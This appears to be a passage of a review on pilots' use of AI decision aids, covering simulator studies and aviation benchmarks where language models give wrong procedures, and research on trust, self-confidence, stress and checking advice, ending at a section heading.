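All eleven pilots with the question-answering assistant took off in the first scenario, lost control and hit the ground at more than 100 miles an hour. Asking what the engine speed should be on take-off could have saved them, because a correct answer would have exposed the fault. But a pilot has little reason to ask that during the take-off run unless the gauge already looks wrong.

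By the second scenario, nine of the eleven pilots had stopped using the assistant. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration and lost trust, and many users disliked its long answers. The pilots may also have been too busy climbing out of a canyon to converse with it. Ordinary users may lose trust less easily. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust.

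The two pilots who did use the assistant got a wrong answer about the flaps, and both crashed. Flaps are panels that extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and many pilots assume this is generally true. But the G36 handbook requires the flaps to be up in these conditions. The assistant's answer followed the rule for training aircraft, even though it could search manuals for the G36.

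### When the pilot and the assistant share a mistake

Two people who independently reach the same answer are more likely to be right than either alone. An assistant that learned from the same flying lore as the pilot is not fully independent of the pilot, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In a hypothetical example, a pilot gets 70 of 100 two-choice questions right and an assistant gets 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, the assistant is right on 56 of the 70 questions the pilot gets right and on 24 of the 30 the pilot gets wrong. They agree on 62 questions, the 56 both get right and the six both get wrong, so their shared answer is right about 90% of the time.

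Now suppose the assistant still gets 80 right but tends to make the same mistakes as the pilot. It is right on 66 of the pilot's 70 correct answers and on only 14 of the other 30. They now agree on 82 questions but are both wrong on 16 of those, so the answer they agree on is right only 80% of the time. A pilot who treats the assistant as an independent opinion would feel 90% sure of that answer, which is ten percentage points too confident.

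The assistant's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a pilot who knew it exactly could still misjudge how much to trust the assistant's agreement. The assistant would also agree more often in the second case, which could easily make it seem more reliable.

### How much the Telluride result proves

The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. If ten pilots flew with LISA, the group size that best fits the 80% figure, then eight of them avoided the first take-off, while none of the other eleven pilots did. A one-sided Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.0002 for a split that uneven arising by chance.

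A bigger problem is that no group flew without an assistant, so the first scenario cannot show whether the question-answering assistant made pilots less careful or just failed to help them. The nine pilots who ignored it in the second scenario are a rough substitute for that missing group, although they chose to ignore it and had just crashed while it was available. Both pilots who used it crashed, so the group's four successes all came from these nine. LISA's users did better than these nine pilots too, and chance would produce such a gap only about 1% of the time.

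According to the paper's abstract, the assistant "led directly to two crashes", but five of the nine pilots who never consulted it in that scenario also crashed, which weakens the claim. If using the assistant had made no difference, there would still be a 38% chance that both users would be among the seven pilots who crashed. The wrong flap setting did reduce the aircraft's performance, but the two pilots might have chosen it without the assistant. There is stronger evidence that the assistant failed to correct a common and dangerous mistake when pilots asked about it directly.

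Arnold and colleagues also left out pilots who declined to fly. Declining was a safe decision in these conditions, so the results make pilots look less cautious than they were. Leaving them out could also have distorted the comparison if one group declined more often than the other.

LISA had several advantages in the test. Its developers ran it, and LISA could probably recognise the dangers because it works from accident reports and the scenarios recreated accidents. LISA also read live flight data, while Arnold and colleagues mention no such connection for the question-answering assistant. LISA's better results may have come from the data, the short messages, the timing or the accuracy of the alerts, and the experiment cannot separate these. A language model that received the same data and alerted pilots at the right moment might do as well. Neither scenario shows what pilots would do if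 LISA missed a danger, or how often it would give false warnings on ordinary flights.

The evidence that wrong answers give pilots false confidence is suggestive at best. Arnold and colleagues write that a pilot with doubts "had them put to rest" by a hallucination. That is a plausible reading, but the survey measured only how helpful pilots found the assistant, on a scale from one to five, and not how sure they were about the flaps before and after the answer. Even the helpfulness scores are doubtful, since some pilots gave the assistant a three or four because they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers.

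### Newer models and the aircraft's own handbook

Claude 3 Opus is now an old model, and newer ones answer aviation questions more accurately. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly about airport ground operations and regulations. The best score rose from roughly 75% in early 2025 to GPT-5.5's 82.7% in June 2026. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in an informal quiz at a conference, but they were a small, self-selected group who answered only some of the questions.

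The true gap may be smaller, because some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong. Brooker and Hughes found two of these errors by looking at questions where nearly all the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On another question, though, nearly all the models agreed on an answer that, as with the flaps, was sensible in general but wrong under the rules that applied. They chose to put safety cones at an aircraft's wingtips, which is common practice, but the manual in question required one under the tail.

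*AeroCopilotBench*, which tested models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found the same pattern in more dangerous situations. Yuan and colleagues read the failed runs of four models that showed their reasoning. At least three of the four gave the same kinds of mistaken reasons for departing from the handbook.

| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What the models did | Their stated reason |
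|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire, Cessna 172S | Open the cabin vents only once the fire is out | Opened them with the fire warning still on | To clear the smoke |
| Voltage fault, Cessna 172S | Switch off the first group of avionics | Left it on | Pilots need it to navigate and communicate |
| Engine fire, Piper PA-44 | Open the cowl flap, which lets cooling air leave the engine | Closed it | To starve the fire of oxygen |
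| Propeller overspeed, Piper PA-44 | Reduce power and airspeed but keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The propeller's speed control must have failed |

A pilot, especially one who half-remembers the procedure, could find any of these reasons persuasive. Ryan reports that Kairós, which makes the FOR-DEC AI system, wants crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning. That should help a crew who know the procedure well, but a clear explanation could make wrong advice more convincing to a crew who share the misconception.

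Better models have improved less on these emergencies than on other tasks. Yuan and colleagues compared the 20 tasks from the affected scenarios with 20 others that were about as hard for the weakest models, which succeeded on roughly 5% of both sets. GPT-5.6-sol, the best model overall, succeeded in 80% of its runs on the other tasks but only 40% on the affected ones. Mistakes by four other models defined the affected set, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-5.6-sol completed all six runs on an engine fire in the Cessna but only one of 12 in the Piper. The two procedures differ in other ways, but a pilot who had seen it handle the first fire perfectly would probably expect it to handle the second.

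In one run, during a simulated electrical fire in the Cessna, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, which kept the fire burning. It then checked the warning panel five times, and the panel showed the fire each time. The model's text suggested that the light might stay on until a reset, and it opened the vents and restored power. A pilot given that explanation by an assistant could lose the benefit of a working warning system.

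The models were also inconsistent. In about 31% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some of its three attempts at the same emergency and failed in others. A fixed-rule aid that gives the right procedure in training will give it again in flight if the inputs are the same, so one good answer from a language model is weaker evidence that the next will be good than one from a fixed-rule aid.

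These failures probably overstate the risk from a finished cockpit product. The models had to recall the procedures without any handbook text, and retrieving that text should correct many of the errors. Developers have also released stronger models since both benchmarks appeared. The results better indicate what happens when the search misses the right page, and the flap answer suggests that having the manual available does not always prevent this kind of mistake.

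Knowledge tests cannot show how much better those models would be in an emergency. Yuan and colleagues also tested six of their models on 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions. Qwen3.5-397B and deepseek-v4-pro scored about the same, but Qwen succeeded in 19% of its emergency runs and deepseek in 46%. A high test score could therefore give an airline or a pilot false confidence in an assistant that has never handled an emergency.

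An assistant could also have the facts right but weigh the risks differently from a pilot. De Morais, Giollo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, put three operational dilemmas to 36 professional pilots and a language model. One was whether to keep to a route through a storm that might damage the aircraft. In all three, every pilot chose the safe option and the model chose the risky one. The model was tiny by current standards, with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so the result is weak evidence about today's assistants. Retrieval would not necessarily correct this type of error, because the manual may contain every relevant fact and still leave the decision to the crew.

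### Trials in simulators and in flight

The Stanford and US Air Force trials came closer to real working conditions than the Telluride experiment. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes how 24 pilots from the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The team wanted to measure the assistant's effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. They used a full-motion simulator at Stanford for faults too dangerous to stage in the air, such as one failure setting off others.

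This design includes flights without the assistant, which Arnold and colleagues' study lacked, and it compares pilots with themselves, which removes differences in skill between groups. But if pilots always flew without the assistant first, practice could explain some of any improvement, and if they met the same fault twice, they would already know the answer the second time. When the university reported the trials in January 2026, it gave no results, and the team had already begun work on a version that could talk to pilots and process images.

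The team had worked to reduce hallucinations, but neither the university nor FlightGlobal mentions a test in which the assistant gave deliberately wrong answers. One of the student test pilots said the flights helped show what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Those observations could show whether pilots checked the assistant's answers, but researchers would need some wrong answers to learn whether checking catches errors.

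Two European projects have tested AI-based assistants with pilots since the Telluride experiment, though neither describes its assistant as a language model. In the JARVIS project's simulator test, 21 commercial pilots flew each scenario with and without the assistant in September and October 2025. CORDIS reports that the researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, and asked about their trust in the assistant. In the DARWIN project, four test pilots made four flights in a light aircraft in May 2025, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025). They acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's illness, and the assistant raised alerts and took over tasks such as suggesting a diversion. Neither account mentions giving pilots deliberately wrong advice.

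Researchers can't rely on such errors occurring by chance in a trial. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerously wrong answer to one important question in 20, and each of 24 pilots asks one important question. On average, about one pilot would get a dangerously wrong answer, and there is a 29% chance that none would. If none did, the assistant could look safe, and the trial wouldn't show how pilots respond when it is wrong.

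## Trust in the aid against the pilot's self-confidence

Lost trust probably explains why most of the Telluride pilots stopped using their language-model assistant. But a pilot who gives up an aid also needs some confidence that they can manage without it, so two pilots who distrust an aid equally might treat it differently. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when their self-confidence is higher.

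### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Lee and Moray's participants, who were not pilots, ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could take over from any of them by hand. They repeatedly rated how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were that they could control the plant themselves. The researchers introduced faults and tracked how these ratings and the use of automation changed.

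Lee (1992) reported four experiments on the plant in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation the paper is based on. In the second, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how people used the three controllers. The third replicated this result with different faults.

Those high percentages do not show how well the rule alone predicts behaviour, because the model also included each person's standing preference for automatic or manual control, which matched their general attitude to automation. It was also a time-series model, which can predict what a person does next from their earlier behaviour, so someone who nearly always leaves a controller on automatic is easy to predict, whatever they think of it.

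The plant also differs from a cockpit emergency. Its operators could switch between automatic and manual control and see what happened, while a pilot may have to act on one recommendation with no second attempt. The operators also had to choose one or the other, whereas a pilot can treat a recommended airport as one piece of information among several.

### The rule in numbers

A simple curve can illustrate the rule, although it is not the model that Lee and Moray fitted. Suppose a pilot rates trust in the aid (T) and self-confidence (S) from 1 to 10:

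P(pilot depends on the aid) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(T − S)))

When the pilot's trust in the aid (T) is 7 and self-confidence (S) is 5, the chance that the pilot depends on the aid is 88%. If self-confidence falls to 3, as it might under stress, the chance rises to 98%. If trust falls to 4 while self-confidence stays at 5, the chance drops to 27%.

The rise from 88% to 98% matters more than it may seem, because the chance that the pilot works without the aid falls from 12% to 2%. Neither the aid nor the pilot's trust in it has changed, so a researcher who measured only trust could not explain the change in behaviour.

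A pilot's general attitude to automation can outweigh the ratings. With trust in the aid (T) at 4 and self-confidence (S) at 5, the pilot has a 27% chance of depending on the aid. If a general liking for automation adds 2 to the difference T − S, the chance rises to 73%, so the pilot usually depends on the aid despite trusting it less than themselves.

The curve also gives 50% whenever the two ratings are equal, so the result is the same for a pilot with two good options (both rated 8) and a pilot with none (both rated 2). Lee and See describe a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, put drivers in a "double-bind" that increased their workload.

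### When high self-confidence protects the pilot

Self-confident pilots are more willing to overrule both good and bad recommendations, so their self-confidence does not necessarily make them safer.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High self-confidence | The pilot may reject good help | The pilot may overrule the aid, which helps only if their own answer is better |
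| Low self-confidence | The pilot usually follows the advice and does well | The pilot usually follows the advice and makes a commission error |

In an invented example, an aid identifies which of two engines has failed and is right on 80 of 100 flights. One pilot, working alone, would be right on 90 of those flights. Another, who is out of practice, would be right on 60. Both are so self-confident that they always act on their own diagnosis, while a third pilot has no self-confidence and always follows the aid. The pilots' errors are unrelated to the aid's.

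| Pilot | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confident and skilled | 18 | 8 | 90 |
| Self-confident and out of practice | 12 | 32 | 60 |
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The out-of-practice pilot rejects most of the wrong advice but would still do much better by following the aid. An experiment that gave pilots only wrong advice would not show this, because self-confidence would appear to protect both confident pilots.

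Whether self-confidence is deserved also depends on how accurate the aid is in that situation. If an unusual failure cuts the aid's accuracy to 50%, the out-of-practice pilot, whose own accuracy is 60%, is right to ignore it. The same self-confidence can therefore be harmful on an ordinary flight and useful in an emergency, even though the pilot's ability has not improved.

Rejecting good information can be as disastrous as accepting bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that people who feel sure of their own knowledge may be less likely to seek or follow AI advice, even when the AI is demonstrably reliable.

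Low self-confidence can also stop a pilot from acting on an error they have noticed. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a paper for the UK's aviation regulator, summarises studies in which pilots were reluctant to correct automation even though they saw that it was not doing what they expected. Low self-confidence is a plausible reason, but the studies do not establish it. The paper also raises the concern that pilots who get out of practice become less inclined to disconnect the autopilot, which would give them even less practice.

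Pilots' self-confidence may be justified for some skills and not for others. Casner (2014) studied 16 pilots and found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument-scanning and aircraft-control skills reasonably well. They had more frequent and serious problems with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. According to Inside Science, they were fairly good at noticing problems but less good at troubleshooting them. This difference matters because most decision aids help with diagnosis and choice, not with handling the controls. A pilot who is justifiably confident about landing by hand in a crosswind may overestimate their ability to work out which engine has failed.

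### Experiments that test the rule

In an experiment published in 2003, Peter de Vries, Cees Midden and Don Bouwhuis had non-pilots plan routes on a computer, either by hand or with an automatic planner, and varied how often each method failed. Errors by the automatic planner lowered trust in it, errors in manual planning lowered self-confidence, and both influenced which method people chose. This broadly supports Lee and Moray, but people also favoured manual planning more than the error rates justified, so their choice was not a neutral comparison of trust and self-confidence.

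Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found less support for the rule. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University judged whether products were faulty, as half of them were, from the length of bars on a screen. The students first worked alone and then with an aid that recommended "sort out" or "pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students, which made it more accurate than they were, and 70% of the time for the others, which made it less accurate. Half of each group also learned after every decision whether they had been right.

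The researchers report performance as sensitivity, a measure of how well someone can tell faulty products from good ones. The table shows this converted to approximate accuracy, assuming no overall bias towards either answer.

| Aid | Student alone | Aid alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 81% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Poor | 81% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

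Without feedback, students with the good aid did not do significantly better than they had alone, although they would have done better by simply obeying it. Students with the poor aid did significantly worse than they had alone.

The ratings explain only part of this. On a five-point scale, the students' average self-confidence was 3.48 after working alone. Their average trust after training was 3.35 for the good aid, which was close to their self-confidence, and 2.53 for the poor one. Under Lee and Moray's rule, most students with the poor aid should have worked alone, but they gave its advice some weight. Students who trusted their aid more were more likely to accept its "pass" advice (a correlation of 0.31), but trust did not predict whether they accepted "sort out" advice, and self-confidence did not predict whether they accepted either kind.

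Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should contribute even when the aid is better than they are, and listen to it when it is worse. They cite an earlier study of advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices. Airline crews train to consult each other, so they may well give some weight to almost any adviser too.

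Telling students whether each decision was right was also only a partial remedy. This feedback made them follow their aid more, and the averages rose for the poor aid as well as the good one. According to the paper's abstract, feedback increased trust, but the results section reports no such effect, so feedback evidently changed what students did without changing how they rated the aid.

This is good evidence against using the rule to identify who will depend on an aid, but weaker evidence against using it to explain how one person changes over time, which the plant experiments followed. A single rating of self-confidence before 200 decisions may also miss important differences between those decisions. A student could be fairly confident overall but very unsure about a particular bar.

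A chess experiment measured confidence more often and got the opposite result. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. The accompanying data paper, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), reports that 100 people solved three practice puzzles and then 30 more, choosing a move before they saw the AI's suggestion. At problem 20, the AI changed from good to poor for one group and from poor to good for the other.

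The same research group asked designers to improve a truss, a framework of connected bars, with help from an AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the designers' confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves had opposite effects on whether they accepted the AI's input, as Lee and Moray would have expected.

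Trust mattered in the bar-judging task, self-confidence in chess, and both in truss design. The results might differ partly because of when the ratings were taken, and partly because the chess players chose a move first and so had a specific choice to be confident in. A pilot who has already chosen an airport when the planner makes its recommendation is in a similar position to the chess players, unlike one who opens the planner with no airport in mind.

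### When the aid changes the pilot's self-confidence

The rule treats trust and self-confidence as separate, but an aid can influence both. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* describes the task, in which more than 270 people predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. They first made predictions alone, and then saw a model's prediction and its confidence level before making their own. Telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the effect.

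If pilots respond in the same way, an aid that displays 95% could make them surer of their own judgement as well as of the advice. A pilot might then report high self-confidence that came mostly from the displayed figure. This self-confidence would not protect against a wrong estimate, because the same figure would have raised the pilot's trust in the aid.

Simply believing that a partner is a machine may also affect people's confidence. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* reports an experiment in which people were less confident when they thought their partner was a machine, even though the researchers had told them the machine was no better than a human partner. The researchers speculate that people assumed it was superior anyway. None of this work involved pilots, who have seen automation fail more often than most people.

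### What happens after an error

An error that the pilot notices usually reduces trust, and the effect can outlast the fault. In the first plant experiment, Lee found that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Carnegie Mellon University reported that in the truss study, poor performance changed people's confidence in the AI but good performance did not. A pilot who loses trust in an aid after one error may therefore need a long run of good advice to regain it.

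On the illustrative curve, if S stays at 5 and an error cuts T from 7 to 4, dependence drops from 88% to 27%. If T then recovers by half a point on each good flight, dependence is only 62% after three good flights and takes six to return to 88%. If an emergency happens on the second flight, the pilot may well ignore advice that is as good as it was before the error.

Whether this is an overreaction depends on what the error reveals about the aid. If an aid has been right 95 times out of 100 and then makes one more mistake of the usual kind, its record falls only to about 94%, so a large loss of trust would make little sense. But if the mistake shows that the aid doesn't account for ice, pilots have good reason to stop trusting its landing distances on icy runways.

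An error that the pilot does not notice does not lower trust, and may even increase it. If an aid underestimates the stopping distance but the runway is very long, the pilot will land safely and may count the advice as another success. If an aid is wrong on 10 of 100 flights and the pilot notices only two of the errors, it will appear to be 98% reliable when it is really 90%.

Trust in an aid can become self-sustaining. Lee found in the fourth plant experiment that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. So the more pilots trust an aid, the fewer of its errors they are likely to catch, and the less reason they will have to revise their opinion of it. Pilots with low self-confidence may be especially prone to this if they rarely work out their own answer to compare with the aid's.

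A pilot may also notice that a decision went badly but misjudge the cause. Chong and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's poor performance. They lost self-confidence and then depended more on the AI, a pattern the researchers call a vicious cycle.

Suppose trust in the aid (T) and the pilot's self-confidence (S) are both 6, so the pilot has a 50% chance of depending on the aid. The pilot then follows bad advice from the aid. If the pilot blames the aid and T falls to 4, the chance of depending on it next time drops to 12%. If the pilot blames themselves and S falls to 4, the chance rises to 88%.

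Pilots might be prone to this kind of self-blame because the captain remains responsible for the decision whatever the aid recommended. Pilots who skipped a check may also be right to blame themselves. But the chess players had no such duty, and their results do not show how often pilots misplace blame. A pilot in a short emergency may make only one important decision with the aid and not learn whether it was right until after landing, so the cycle is more likely to form over a series of flights, or in a long emergency like Qantas flight 32, where the crew worked through one message after another.

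In the truss study, participants' self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it improved or worsened. If pilots react similarly, a software update that improves an aid could temporarily make them less sure of themselves. That would be harmless while the advice was good, but it would make them less likely to challenge the aid the next time it was wrong.

### Evidence from pilots

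In the 1990s, the human-factors researcher Victor Riley gave students and airline pilots the same kind of simple computer task, in which they could hand part of the work to automation that sometimes failed. The pilots relied on the automation more than the students did, so professional experience does not necessarily make people sceptical of it. In the route-planning experiment, by contrast, people leaned towards doing the work themselves. In terms of the curve, students and pilots may start with different standing preferences, so results from students could underestimate how readily pilots use an aid.

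Riley's task was very different from flying, though, and pilots may have used the automation more because their jobs had taught them that automation is usually worth using. In their 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and people differ so much that use is difficult to predict.

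A US Army study supports that caution. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, asked 17 serving military aviators to do several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to switch it on for tasks that needed constant adjustment, such as tracking, and more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high.

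With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Its main measures also did not include self-confidence, so it did not directly test Lee and Moray's rule. Still, it is another case in which trust ratings did not match behaviour, this time among working aviators, who also scored better when they used the automation more.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a rare account of trust during real flights. It covers about 200 hours of tests, between 2021 and 2023, of a small two-seat aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers watched the recordings and estimated how their trust had changed, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). They also estimated the minimum trust they had needed to leave the automation in control.

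That threshold played much the same role as self-confidence in Lee and Moray's rule, but it also reflected risk. It was very low while the aircraft was taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch when the risk seemed high and moved away from it in cruise. A pilot could therefore become more ready to take over without losing any trust.

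Pilots also took over for reasons that had little to do with safety. One sometimes preferred to taxi by hand because the automation accelerated and braked so gently that the pilot became impatient. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, the pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they were flying, although they knew that the automation could control the aircraft more precisely. Their self-confidence seems to have outweighed what they knew about their own ability, or perhaps they simply wanted to be in control during an unpleasant ride.

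The study is more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them. Five people estimated their trust long after the flights, based partly on their own body language and on when they had disengaged the autopilot. It is circular to infer low trust from a disengagement and then use low trust to explain it. Several of the researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system. The analysis covered normal flights, not emergencies.

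Hobbs and Li cite a study of an automatic ground-collision system in which one pilot expected that a single error would probably lead pilots to turn it off. They argue that people often start by assuming automation is perfect and lose trust quickly when it fails. One pilot's prediction is weak evidence of what pilots would do. Turning a system off after one error may be reasonable if it takes control of the aircraft close to the ground, where one wrong manoeuvre could be fatal. This would be harder to justify for a planner that only recommends an airport, because the pilot can reject a bad recommendation and still consider the next one.

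### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Training might help people judge both an aid and themselves. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. The cadets receive military training and some teaching about AI but are not trained pilots. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had a few seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. On most trials, an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and the person could change their answer.

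On the easier trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets may have had better reason to trust themselves. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of ability. The researchers did not report how confident people were in each answer, so the experiment cannot show whether self-confidence made the difference.

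The cadets did not appear to be any better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret, because the researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet the comparison includes 516 cadet trials, almost as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (about 519, based on the paper's percentages). If they counted all of these, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

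The cadets were also more sensitive than the public to what they read about the adviser. They switched answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not indicate which advice was better. A pilot could make the same understandable mistake by giving extra weight to a certified aid in an emergency that the certification tests never covered.

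Training is only one possible explanation for the difference between the groups. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets all attended one selective American institution. The experiment also did not test omission errors, because no participant had a chance to catch a danger the adviser failed to mention.

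## What stress and time pressure do to checking

A pilot who normally checks an aid's advice may fail to do so in an emergency. Time may be short, a damaged aircraft may need most of the pilot's attention, and the event may come as a shock. These pressures often occur together, but they interfere with checking in different ways.

### Startle, surprise, workload and time pressure

*Startle* is a fast physical and emotional reaction to something sudden that is also intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. *Surprise* is a slower response to an event that does not fit what the pilot expected. Lightning in a forecast thunderstorm can startle a pilot without greatly surprising them, while a display that quietly goes blank can surprise them without greatly startling them. *Workload* is how much the pilot's tasks demand of them, and *time pressure* is a shortage of time to do those tasks.

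| | Attention | Memory | Options considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | Jumps to the noise, flash or threat | Stress takes up working memory, which holds the facts in current use | The pilot may react before comparing any |
| Surprise | Turns to whatever does not fit, if the pilot notices it | The search for an explanation takes up working memory | The pilot may consider only those that suit the old explanation |
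| High workload | Switches between competing tasks | The pilot can hold fewer facts in mind | Fewer, because comparing them competes with flying |
| Time pressure | Each source gets a shorter look, or none | The pilot has less time to recall or look up what is missing | The pilot may stop at the first acceptable one |

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines startle and surprise in one model. Its central idea is that pilots interpret what they see through a *frame*, a mental structure built from experience that links separate observations into an explanation and suggests what to do. If a reading conflicts strongly enough with the frame, pilots are surprised and have to adjust or replace it. Replacing it takes slow, deliberate thought, which is especially vulnerable to stress. Stress also draws attention away from the pilot's goals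 and towards whatever is most striking, and makes familiar, simple solutions more attractive.

In one case from 2013, a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane climbed unexpectedly because the crew had selected the wrong autopilot mode, and they disconnected the autopilot. When the aircraft later began to bank left, they blamed the autopilot again. The cause was a leftover rudder deflection, and the crew took 80 seconds to realise that the autopilot was off.

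Landman and colleagues' model suggests why stress could make a wrong diagnosis harder to catch, although they did not design it to explain decision aids. The diagnosis gives the pilot a ready-made frame when building one is most difficult. A missing warning, by contrast, leaves the old frame in place, so the pilot may feel neither surprise nor stress and have no reason to start checking.

It is unclear whether startle or surprise does more harm. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a count of US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 involved surprise and 134 involved startle. In an article by Montague for Delft University of Technology, Landman doubted that a flinch had ever caused a crash and saw more danger in having to resolve a surprise while highly stressed.

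A later experiment by Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found a clearer effect of startle. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios in a motion simulator while listening to spoken digits and clicking a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Their responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no significant effect of its own.

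Moving from the lowest startle score to the highest would therefore add about 0.2 seconds to response time. An engine failure added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise, and it cut accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Startle had no significant effect on accuracy. Responses soon recovered after a lightning strike but stayed slow throughout the 28 seconds of measurement after failures that made the aircraft harder to control. So the work of flying a damaged aircraft may hinder checking more than the initial shock does. However, the pilots knew they were in no danger, and classifying digits is much simpler than questioning a diagnosis, where surprise might matter more.

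### A four-minute budget

Suppose a pilot has four minutes to accept or reject an airport that a planner recommends. The recommendation depends on six inputs, and verifying each from a separate source takes 50 seconds. (The figures in this example are invented.) Checking everything would take 300 seconds, but the pilot has only 240. The pilot can check four inputs and have 40 seconds left to decide.

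The table lists the inputs in the order the planner displays them. The middle column gives the chance that each input is the wrong one, assuming one is wrong.

| Input | Chance that it is the wrong one | Checked when working down the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Runway length | 5% | Yes |
| Approach equipment | 5% | Yes |
| Weather | 10% | Yes |
| Fuel on arrival | 15% | Yes |
| Braking conditions | 25% | No |
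| Failed systems included in the landing distance | 40% | No |

With the same number of checks, a pilot would find the error 35% of the time by working down the list and 90% of the time by working up from the bottom.

Now suppose the planner has left a brake fault out of its calculation, so its landing distance is too short. The pilot confirms the first four inputs, runs out of time and accepts the airport. The four successful checks reassure the pilot, even though they covered the inputs least likely to be wrong. If the chance of an error somewhere was 20% at the start, it is still about 14% after these checks. Confirming the last four inputs on the list instead would have reduced it to about 2%.

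The pilot could still be well calibrated by remembering which two checks are missing and allowing for them, but would be overconfident if they treated the whole recommendation as verified. Rereading the planner's own six figures might take only 30 seconds and would feel thorough, but it could not reveal that any of them was wrong.

Checking all six inputs won't reveal a danger the planner doesn't monitor, such as a closed runway. Extra time helps only if the pilot uses it to ask what the planner leaves out.

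Stress and workload can leave time for even fewer checks. Only three fit if interruptions stretch each check to 70 seconds, or if the pilot first spends 80 seconds on a mistaken explanation, as the Brisbane crew did. An aid can recover some time. In the German diversion study, recommendations saved 85 seconds after the engine failure, which would allow one more check if the pilot spent that time checking. A second pilot could also take over some of the checks, although one of them must still fly the aircraft.

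### Following wrong advice and deciding well overall

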